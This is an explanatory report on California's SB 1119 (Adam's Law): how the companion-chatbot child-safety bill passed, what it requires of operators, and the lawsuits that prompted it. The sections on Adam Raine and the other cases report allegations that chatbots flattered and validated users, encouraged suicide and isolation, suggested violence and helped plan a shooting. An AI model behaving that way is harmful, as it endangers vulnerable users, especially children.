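# How California passed SB 1119 (Adam's Law), and who supported it

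## What is SB 1119, and how does a California bill become law?

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is a California statute on the safety of children who use companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse like humans and can sustain a relationship with a user over many interactions. The statute defines a child as anyone under 18. Companies that offer these chatbots in California, which the statute calls "operators", must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Operators that let children use their chatbots must also assess the risks before release, restrict some features by default, respond to signs of suicide or self-harm and, if they are large enough, hire independent auditors. The name honors Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

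Three Democrats led the bill: Senator Steve Padilla of San Diego and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of Orinda and Buffy Wicks of Oakland. Padilla is formally the author and the other two are among eight coauthors, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's copy of the official text and record. In Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the joint press release on the bill's passage, all three present themselves as its authors. The Legislature passed the bill on August 31, 2026, with almost no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, along with a dozen other bills on children's online safety, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its duties begin six months later.

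### What counts as a companion chatbot

SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, which Newsom signed in 2025. Under that definition, a companion chatbot is an AI system that people address in ordinary language, that adapts its human-like replies to what they tell it, and that can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and keeping a relationship going from one interaction to the next.

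Whether the law covers a chatbot depends largely on the word "capable". Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers built it for. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to may qualify even if nobody advertised it as a companion. They cautiously conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

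Legislative staff were less cautious. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, starts with obvious companion chatbots such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, whose makers openly market artificial personas for friendship, romance, mentoring or therapy. Staff wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots too. They argued that many general-purpose systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic, meaning that they flatter or agree with the user. Staff also cited promotional remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT can "act like a friend".

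A committee analysis does not bind a court, but the bill's opponents read the definition just as broadly and objected to it for that reason. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained to the committee that rules for companions would also govern a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

SB 243's definition excludes three kinds of product. The broadest exclusion covers bots used only for customer service, a company's own operations, research, technical assistance or similar work. It does not cover an assistant that helps with spreadsheets and also keeps lonely users company. The second exclusion is for video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The third is for stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to stir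 the user's emotions.

SB 1119 adds two exemptions based on who offers the chatbot. It exempts colleges and universities that provide one exclusively for educational settings, and employers that provide one exclusively to their own personnel for work. The education exemption does not mention schools for younger students.

A third law uses the same definition. On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom also signed SB 867, another Padilla bill, which bans until 2031 toys that contain a companion chatbot. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), repeats the definition unchanged and adds only a definition of "toy".

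### SB 243, the law already in force

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections tailored to minors.

Most of SB 243 protects users of every age. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), requires an operator to tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Before letting a chatbot talk to users, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and the operator must publish its details. Operators must also warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

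Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor:

- It must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be fooled.
- At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

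SB 243 gives minors extra protections only when an operator "knows" they are minors, but it does not require operators to find out how old their users are. A company that never asked could therefore owe a 13-year-old no more than it owes an adult.

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation, and the office will post the data online. Anyone injured by a violation can already sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is called a private right of action, which means the injured person can go to court without waiting for a public prosecutor.

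SB 1119 replaces SB 243's three duties toward known minors with a much longer set and leaves the rest of that law in place. The section that deletes the old duties has no delayed start date, but the section that adds the new ones begins on July 1, 2027. On a plain reading, neither set will bind operators in the first half of 2027, although the general disclosure rule and the suicide protocol will still cover all users, including children.

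### The age signal

The other law that SB 1119 builds on is AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, a Wicks bill that Newsom signed on the same day as SB 243. It moves age collection from individual apps to the device. Under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.501* (2026), the maker of an operating system must ask the account holder for the birth date or age of the device's user during account setup. For a child's device, the account holder is a parent or guardian.

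Apps never receive the birth date, only a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches the app, and from then on, as Eichen and Leong explain, the law treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age range. For apps, this largely closes the loophole created by the word "knows" in SB 243. The scheme starts in 2027. The bracket is only as accurate as what the account holder entered, and because the signal was designed for apps, it does not help much when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. Wicks proposed extending the act to websites in a 2026 bill, AB 1856.

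### From introduction to signature

California has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly, and a bill must pass both with identical wording. "SB" marks a bill that began in the Senate, and "AB" one that began in the Assembly. SB 867, the toy bill, is a useful example of the process because it had the same author as SB 1119 and reached the governor on the same afternoon. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) gives its dated history.

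Padilla introduced SB 867 on January 5, 2026. It went first to the Senate Rules Committee, which decides which committees will hear a bill, and nobody could act on it for a month. It then went to a policy committee, which examines a bill on its merits and can ask for amendments. The Senate's privacy committee approved the bill 9 to 0 on April 6. A bill that touches several subjects may have to clear more than one policy committee; SB 1119 also went through the Senate's judiciary committee.

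The bill then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which considers its cost to the state. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119* (2026) lists "significant" one-time costs for the Attorney General to write regulations and "major" yearly costs to publish a report on audits. The committee puts bills with substantial costs on a holding list called the suspense file, then decides on all of them at a single hearing. Many bills die there without public debate on their merits, and others advance only with amendments. SB 867 went onto the Senate's suspense file on April 20 and came off, amended, on May 14.

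The full Senate then passed the bill 39 to 0 on May 28, and the process started again in the Assembly. A policy committee considered the bill in June, and it went to the Assembly's own suspense file on July 1. It was released with more amendments on August 13. The Assembly amended it again on the floor on August 27 and passed it 74 to 1 on August 31. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again to accept the changes. It held this vote, called concurrence, the same day.

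Two of SB 1119's three authors chair Assembly committees on the bill's route. Bauer-Kahan chairs the privacy committee and Wicks chairs the Appropriations Committee, so the two people best placed to hold up the bill in the Assembly were backing it. They also had a twin bill, AB 2023, which started in the Assembly and moved through the Senate. Twin bills give authors a second chance if one stalls, since only one needs to pass. On August 30, the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). The inactive file holds bills whose backers are not asking for a floor vote.

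The governor can then sign the bill or veto it. In 2025, Newsom signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter one by Bauer-Kahan. After the governor signs a bill, the Secretary of State gives the new law a chapter number, which is why official records describe an enacted bill as "chaptered". SB 867 became Chapter 189 of the Statutes of 2026, and SB 1119 became Chapter 190.

### How organizations take a position

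In the California Legislature, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposed it and works to pass it. SB 1119 had no outside sponsor, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "author-sponsored". Other organizations can state their positions by writing to the committee that is about to hear a bill. Committee staff summarize the letters in their analysis and list the senders at the end. A stance recorded in that list is called a registered position.

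On July 1, staff listed ten organizations in support of SB 1119, including the Los Angeles Unified School District and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and media. Another listed supporter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also wanted a ban on training AI systems on children's conversations.

"Support if amended" means that an organization is withholding its support until it gets specified changes. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, took this position and asked for audits every two years instead of every year. Most of the business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, chose "oppose unless amended", which means they would drop their opposition if they got the changes they wanted. This position keeps a group in negotiations, which flat opposition may not. Only the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, appeared under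 plain "Opposition", though the staff's summary described its position as oppose unless amended.

These lists can be incomplete. The one at the end of the July analysis omits Oakland Privacy and the other support-if-amended groups, though they appear in the body. It also omits the California Catholic Conference, which staff described in the body as a supporter. A group's position also applies to a particular draft of the bill. TechNet's letter objected to a rule on notifying parents within 24 hours, but the version before the committee gave operators 12 hours, so TechNet was probably responding to earlier wording.

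For a sign-on letter, one group drafts the text and others add their names, often with no chance to set conditions of their own. The organizers can address it to the governor, the press or the public, and no committee has to record who signed. In March 2026, for example, a coalition published an open letter against a chatbot ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed. Committee staff cited that letter in a footnote as background. However, a joint letter sent to a committee may put each signatory on the official list, as seems to have happened with the coalition that the Chamber of Commerce led against SB 1119.

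The difference affects any count of the bill's supporters. Only ten names were registered on July 1, but about 250 organizations reportedly backed Adam's Law. The rest must have registered later or with a different committee, or shown their support in another way, such as by signing a shared letter.

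## What does Adam's Law require of chatbot companies?

Adam's Law consists of sections 21810 to 21818 of California's Business and Professions Code, and GovBuddy reproduces the full text. Most of it applies only to operators that let children use their chatbots, but every operator must first address its users' ages.

### Checking ages or treating everyone as a child

Under section 21811, operators that choose to determine each user's age must start with the age signal. Operators can skip the age checks if they give everyone the children's protections. Adults would then get the children's default settings too, including a two-hour daily limit, and the operator could not change those settings until it actually knows that the user is not a child.

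The law is less clear about what else an operator must do if it takes the second option. Section 21811 requires it to extend the chat protections and the limits on advertising and data to everyone, but does not mention risk assessments or audits. Those duties apply to an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined", so an operator that treats everyone as a child could argue that it is exempt because it has not determined anyone's age. A court might well reject that argument, since such an operator plainly does allow child users.

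For operators that do check ages, AB 1856, a companion law Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, narrows the gap in the age signal for people who use a web browser. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the signal that an app receives also counts when the user logs in to the company's website from the same device. The company must normally treat the signal as the main evidence of age. If it has "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong, such as a different age that a parent gave for the child's account, it must use that information instead.

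Someone who only uses the website may produce no signal. In that case, Eichen and Leong explain, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law and have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. In May 2026, the Attorney General proposed regulations on how to do this and was due to finish them by the end of the year. The draft would let companies estimate a user's age from their face, check government identification or use cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. Asking users to state their age or setting a minimum age in the terms of service would not be enough.

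Under Adam's Law, an operator that keeps children out must check ages and publish a general description of how it does so, but it does not have to conduct a risk assessment, offer parental controls or undergo an audit. It must still follow SB 243's disclosure rule and suicide protocol. For a company with few young users, excluding them may be the cheapest way to comply.

### Risk assessments and safety policies

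Operators that admit children must complete a written risk assessment before releasing a new companion chatbot or a substantially modified one. A substantial modification is an update that materially changes the chatbot's functions or performance. A chatbot already on the market needs no assessment until its first such update, which will probably come soon because companies update these products often.

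The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for the four covered harms: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusion on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The thresholds are fairly high. An intrusion on privacy must be "highly offensive", and psychological harm must be both severe and reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child". The "reasonable child" wording could exclude harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

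Operators choose their own tests. They must cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted, and describe any other tests they ran and any child safety experts who helped develop new ones. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that decision. Operators must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they found, and document those steps. An operator can use one assessment for several comparable chatbots, or reuse one it prepared under a similar law.

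The law does not require an operator to publish the assessment or send it to the state, but the operator must post a child safety policy on its website and keep it accurate. The policy describes in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent covered harms, how the operator identifies children, and how it meets the rules on crises, default settings, harmful outputs, advertising and data.

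### Settings that only a parent can change

By default, a child's chatbot must not use earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications. It must also limit each continuous session to one hour and total chatting to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, through an account linked to the child's. If no parent links an account, the defaults stay in place, even for a 17-year-old.

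The daily time limit covers all companion chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who reaches it can switch to a competitor's. The text also sets no minimum break between sessions.

The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may store their past conversations so that they can continue them later, as long as it does not use the conversations to build lasting profiles. The text also appears to let an operator leave memory on by default for this age group if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics it has identified as risky. For children of any age, the definition of memory excludes information that the operator needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences.

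Operators must let parents adjust each default and, if the child is under 16, block access altogether. Adam's Law does not require a parent's consent before a child starts using a chatbot, so the effect of these controls depends largely on whether parents know they exist. Operators must promote the controls through reminders, tutorials or similar means. They must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. The first test is due by January 1, 2028, and another is due every two years after that.

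### Replies that operators must try to prevent

An operator must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from doing 14 things with a child:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating, or encouraging the child to hurt someone else
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device
- engaging in obscene or sexually abusive material, or depicting the child or anyone else in it
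- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using excessive praise or flattery
- discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
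- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or another appropriate adult
- encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot or get around parental controls
- delivering advertising in the chat that breaks the law's advertising rules.

The duty is to take reasonable measures, so a single bad reply does not prove a violation. A company can test whether its chatbot claims to be human, but it will have to judge when praise is "disproportionate to the context". The rule on emotional support is also hard to apply, because a kind reply to an unhappy child could encourage the child to come back for more. The statute explicitly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

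Operators must also tell children, in language suited to their age, that they are dealing with AI, and repeat the notice periodically during long conversations. SB 243 set a three-hour interval for these reminders, but Adam's Law doesn't specify one. Few children will chat for three hours at a stretch if the one-hour default stays on.

### Advertising and personal data

Adam's Law allows advertising to children but restricts how operators can target it. Operators may not target ads using a child's activity across other companies' sites and services, or personal information from the child's conversations. They may choose ads using the child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session, so a teenager who asks about running shoes may see an ad for them. They may not use this information to build a profile, and they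 must label every ad clearly.

Operators may not sell personal information they gather from children through a chatbot. They may use or share it only when necessary to provide the service the child asked for, protect safety and security, obey the law or defend legal claims. The law's section on personal information does not mention training AI systems on children's conversations, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy had wanted to ban. Whether training is "necessary" to provide or maintain a service is therefore open to dispute.

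The same section forbids operators from using dark patterns in the features and controls the law requires. Dark patterns are designs that substantially undermine a user's ability to choose freely.

### Suicide and self-harm

Every operator that lets children use its chatbot must have a documented protocol to reduce the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to them. The protocol must include timely support within the service and a clear referral to a hotline or other crisis service.

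A stricter rule applies when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent. It may do both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so.

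Under the enacted text, an operator that connects a child to the 988 crisis line does not have to tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The press release from Senator Steve Padilla and his coauthors gives a different impression, listing "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is such a threat.

The press release also mentions notice when an operator knows that a child has engaged in self-harm, and this description is closer to the bill's text. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations", it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if that is practicable at all. The quoted phrase could mean either that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to the harm.

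In the same circumstances, the operator must keep any conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. This duty also applies when an operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat. On a plain reading, it does not apply when the operator only offers a connection to 988, so the operator may then delete the conversation unless it later learns that the child came to serious harm or another law requires it to keep the record.

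### A 15-year-old in July 2027

Suppose a 15-year-old installs a chatbot app in July 2027. When the app first launches, its operator must request the age signal, which puts the teenager in the 13-to-15 bracket. All four default settings then apply. During the conversation, the operator must give usage reminders and make clear that the teenager is talking to an AI. If the operator released or substantially modified the chatbot that month, it should already have completed a risk assessment.

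The operator must end the session after an hour unless a parent has changed the limit. The time limit has no exception for emergencies, but the crisis protocol calls for timely support within the service. These requirements are hard to reconcile if a teenager expresses an intent to self-harm just as the hour ends. The operator could close the chat and leave a crisis referral on the screen, but cutting off a teenager in distress might itself do harm.

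The operator must always refer the teenager to a crisis service. It must also judge whether the threat is credible and imminent. The statute does not define those words, set a deadline or require a human to make the decision. If the threat meets that test and a parent's account is linked, the operator can notify the parent, offer a direct connection to 988, or do both. If no parent's account is linked, it must offer the connection. If it later learns that the teenager seriously self-harmed, it must try to reach a parent and preserve the conversation.

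### Audits

*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes Adam's Law as the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits. An auditor examines whether the operator has policies and controls to comply with the law, how it tested its safety measures, and where it did not meet the requirements.

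The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that comes later. Operators must then get an audit every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Until 2032, the audit rules exempt any operator whose gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year. The exemption could cover many specialist companion apps, but the largest technology companies will have to comply from the start.

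SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, also became law. AB 1405 became law on September 9, so the second version should apply. It omits the first version's detailed rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. That certification requirement still appears in the official summary at the top of SB 1119.

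AB 1405 bars registered auditors from seeking jobs with a company while auditing it, or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state must set up the register by January 1, 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may perform audits covered by AB 1405. An operator that commissions its first audit early, in 2028, might use an auditor who is not yet subject to those rules, though SB 1119 would still require the auditor to be an independent third party.

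Within 30 business days of an audit, the operator must send the California Attorney General a summary, which a company officer must confirm is accurate. The bill authors' press release describes audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General", but the Attorney General needs cause to request the full report, and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information. The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law. The public gets a shorter summary on the operator's website within 90 days.

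The press release also describes an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General". The statute requires each operator to let outsiders report child safety incidents directly to it, and separately requires the Attorney General to set up a complaint system for consumers. No provision specifically puts the operators' reporting channels under the Attorney General's supervision.

### When the duties begin

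| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect, including the rule on determining age |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, default settings, output rules, record-keeping, and limits on advertising and data |
| January 1, 2028 | First tests of safety features with children and parents; the Attorney General's complaint system |
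| January 1, 2029 | First audits of chatbots already on the market |
| January 1, 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with revenue under $500 million |

The age rule will have little practical effect in its first six months, because the protections that depend on it start in July. The age signal will also take time to reach existing devices, because AB 1856 gives makers of operating systems until July 1, 2027 to let people enter an age on devices set up before 2027.

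### Penalties and lawsuits

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some county and city attorneys can sue an operator for violating any part of Adam's Law. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. A single intentional violation that affected 1,000 children could cost an operator up to $15 million. Prosecutors can also recover reasonable attorney's fees, but under the law only the Attorney General can seek a court order to stop a violation or a declaration that one occurred.

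A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue, or a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session's main AI and privacy bills, notes that the other bills left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. Families can seek actual damages, attorney's fees and costs, a court order and any other relief the court considers proper. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law does not guarantee a minimum award for each violation.

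This private right of action covers five sets of duties: the crisis protocol, usage reminders and related safeguards, default settings and parental controls, notices that the chatbot is AI, and measures against harmful outputs. Families cannot sue under Adam's Law over an operator's failure to check ages, assess risks, preserve records or commission an audit. The press release is only partly right to list "parental notice" among the grounds for a family's lawsuit. A family can sue over the notice that an operator may give about an imminent threat, because that notice is part of the crisis protocol. The duty to notify a parent after a death or serious self-harm is in a different section, which only public prosecutors can enforce.

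Private plaintiffs also cannot base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation of Adam's Law. They keep any claims they have under other laws, such as claims for negligence or a defective product, because section 21817 adds the new remedies to existing ones.

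## Who was Adam Raine, and why does the law bear his name?

Adam Raine grew up in Orange County, California. He began using ChatGPT in 2024 for help with homework, later confided in it about his distress, and died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of what the public knows about Adam's conversations with the chatbot comes from the lawsuit, which presents his parents' side of the case.

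*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis for an April 20 hearing, quotes an account of Adam's story from *The Guardian*. Adam first asked ChatGPT about subjects such as geometry and chemistry. In the fall of 2024, he asked it why he felt lonely, bored and anxious, and why he had no happiness. In this account, the chatbot asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings and explained the idea of emotional numbness, but did not urge him to seek mental health care. The complaint alleges that Adam came to rely on ChatGPT for emotional support and for advice about his suicidal thoughts, according to an April 2026 news report carried by ArcaMax.

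### What his parents allege

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide over several months. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarizes their main claims: that the chatbot validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. In *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, a press release from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office, the legislators behind the bill highlighted another claim, that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one who could understand his pain.

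According to the same release, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The count shows how much of the conversation concerned suicide, but it could include messages urging him to call a suicide hotline, so it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT encouraged suicide than the content of particular replies.

The parents' broadest claim is that Adam's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" in GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT when he was using it. (OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024; the Senate analysis gives the year as 2023.) Predictability matters because a company is generally liable for negligence only if it could reasonably have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. OpenAI has a better defense if a few replies went wrong in a way nobody could have anticipated than if it built a product that tends to agree with users and knew that some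 of them would be suicidal.

Assembly staff explained how such a tendency can arise. After training a model on a huge body of text, the developer adjusts it using people's feedback on its replies. People often like replies that agree with them, so this step can teach the model to validate whatever the user believes. Staff were describing chatbots in general, and whether this happened in Adam's conversations is a question for the court.

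In an August 2024 report on GPT-4o, published before Adam died, OpenAI disclosed that some early testers had used language suggesting that they were forming a bond with the model. It called for more study of how such attachments might develop over longer periods. Senate staff quoted this passage shortly before discussing the Raine case. The passage helps the parents show that OpenAI had thought about emotional reliance, but it does not fully support their conclusion. OpenAI was writing largely about the effects of a human-like voice and described the examples as apparently benign, and the quoted passage does not concern suicide.

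### OpenAI's answer and its new controls

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2025, denying responsibility and arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also contended that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the full record showed the chatbot directing him to seek help more than 100 times.

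These claims are no more proven than the parents', and some claims from both sides could be true. A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line in one reply and say something dangerous in another. The harder disagreement is over what OpenAI should have expected. The company treats a teenager's breach of its terms as misuse, while the parents argue that the product's design led to their son's death. The rule on users' ages in Adam's Law will make OpenAI's argument harder to use in future cases.

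In early September 2025, soon after the Raines sued, OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT. Parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, then control the rules for how ChatGPT behaved with their child and turn off features such as memory and chat history. OpenAI promised to notify parents when its system detected that a teenager was in acute distress.

OpenAI's announcement anticipated several parts of Adam's Law, including linked accounts and parental control over memory, but OpenAI did not admit that the earlier design was at fault. The main difference is that a parent had to link an account and turn memory off under OpenAI's plan, whereas under the law it is generally off by default. OpenAI's promise to alert parents went further than the law, which does not always require notifying them.

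### Where the lawsuit stands

It is unclear how close the Raines' case was to trial in late 2026. In April, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that "not a single one" of the chatbot platforms had been held accountable for its failures. Assembly staff still wrote in their case summary for the July 1 hearing that ChatGPT had "allegedly" done what the parents describe.

OpenAI also faces many other plaintiffs. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix also count five new complaints by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization that represents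 families in such cases, announced three suits of its own on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

These additional lawsuits came after Newsom had signed the bill, so they played no part in its passage, and they do not prove the Raines' allegations. Adam's Law will not decide the Raines' case, because its main duties begin in July 2027, more than two years after Adam died. His parents have to rely on law that already existed.

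### How the case reached the Legislature

California lawmakers were working to regulate companion chatbots before Adam died. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and the bill was already well advanced when the Raines sued late in that year's session. According to *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025), public attention to the bill grew after the case became known and after the disclosure of internal Meta documents about the company's chatbots. The two events were so close together that it is hard to say how much of the attention was due to the Raines' case.

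On October 6, 2025, Adam's parents and 153 other parents called on Governor Gavin Newsom to sign two bills on children's online safety, one of them about AI chatbots. The other parents had also lost children, in deaths they linked to social media or AI. Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety* (2025) announced the appeal and named the Raines in its subheading. The chatbot bill was probably AB 1064, the Bauer-Kahan bill that Common Sense Media sponsored and Newsom vetoed that month.

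Maria Raine went to Sacramento in April 2026 for the first committee hearings on SB 1119 and its twin bill, AB 2023. She testified in support at one hearing and appeared with the bills' authors at a press conference. In their press release, Bauer-Kahan said that what happened to Adam "is not an edge case; it is a warning". The Raines had used almost the same terms in their complaint, where they denied that his death was a glitch or an edge case. They were arguing that one company was liable, and Bauer-Kahan used their argument to call for regulating the whole industry.

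The bill's authors and the committee staff handled the allegations differently. In April the authors stated as fact that ChatGPT had "encouraged and coached" Adam to end his life, and wrote that court filings had "revealed" details that came from the complaint. They repeated the coaching claim in their August release. A court filing can show what a chatbot wrote if it reproduces the messages accurately, but it cannot settle whether those messages caused a death.

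Staff of both privacy committees were more careful and attributed the claims to the family, but they worked from secondary accounts. The Senate's staff cited *The Guardian*, and the Assembly's staff cited a newsletter by the writer Luiza Jarovsky, even for messages they attributed to the complaint. Legislators who relied on these analyses would have read the parents' case at some length. Neither the Senate analysis nor the Assembly's account of the case included OpenAI's defense, although Assembly staff did describe the company's new parental controls.

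### The other cases lawmakers cited

Adam's case was one of several before the committees, and some of the others involved a different company, Character.AI. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with its chatbots. Her family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. Assembly staff also mentioned the death of Sewell Setzer III, which led to one of several lawsuits against the company. Character.AI later announced a ban on users under 18.

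The Assembly's list includes two more suicides that followed conversations with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, those of a 17-year-old in Georgia and a 23-year-old in Texas. The children's protections in Adam's Law would not have covered the 23-year-old if the operator had correctly identified him as an adult.

Some cases did not end in suicide. Senate staff described a 17-year-old with autism, identified only as J.F., who began to harm himself and withdrew from his family while using Character.AI. His mother found screenshots in which one chatbot had brought up self-harm and another had suggested that killing his parents could be an acceptable response to their rules. Assembly staff added cases of violence against other people, including a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped the 18-year-old attacker plan it.

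Staff selected cases in which something had gone badly wrong and presented them as allegations, so the list shows what worried lawmakers but not how often chatbots contribute to such harm. The earliest death on the list came well over a year before Adam's, and the cases involving Character.AI gave lawmakers a reason to write rules for more than ChatGPT.

### When the bill became "Adam's Law"

SB 1119 was introduced on February 17, 2026, under the title "Companion chatbots: children's safety". Committee staff used that title in April and July. It remained the official subject line after Newsom signed the bill, so the subject line alone doesn't show when the name "Adam's Law" was adopted.

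Other evidence suggests that the name was added in August. The bills' authors wrote about Adam in their April release but referred to the bills only by number. Assembly staff did not mention the name when they summarized the June 25 version. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) reproduces a June 17 version of the twin bill, which opens with the definitions and does not contain the name either. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only two later amendments to SB 1119, on August 17 and August 28, so one of them almost certainly added the name.

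Section 21810 of the enacted version, which GovBuddy also reproduces, reads in full: "This chapter shall be known as 'Adam's Law.'" It does not mention Adam's surname, ChatGPT or how he died, so the Legislature could honor him without deciding whether his parents' allegations were true.

The rule against chatbots claiming a special understanding of a child closely matches one of those allegations, and it also appears to have been added in August. By June, the bill already had a rule against discouraging children from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult.

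Senator Steve Padilla and his coauthors were using the name publicly by August 31, when the bill passed. In their press release, they wrote that they had named the law after Adam, whom they called "a beloved son, brother, and friend". The name was in the bill's text by August 28 at the latest, so they may have used it publicly somewhat earlier. The Senate had first passed the bill on May 19, by 39 votes to 0, so the name cannot account for that result, although senators already knew about the case.

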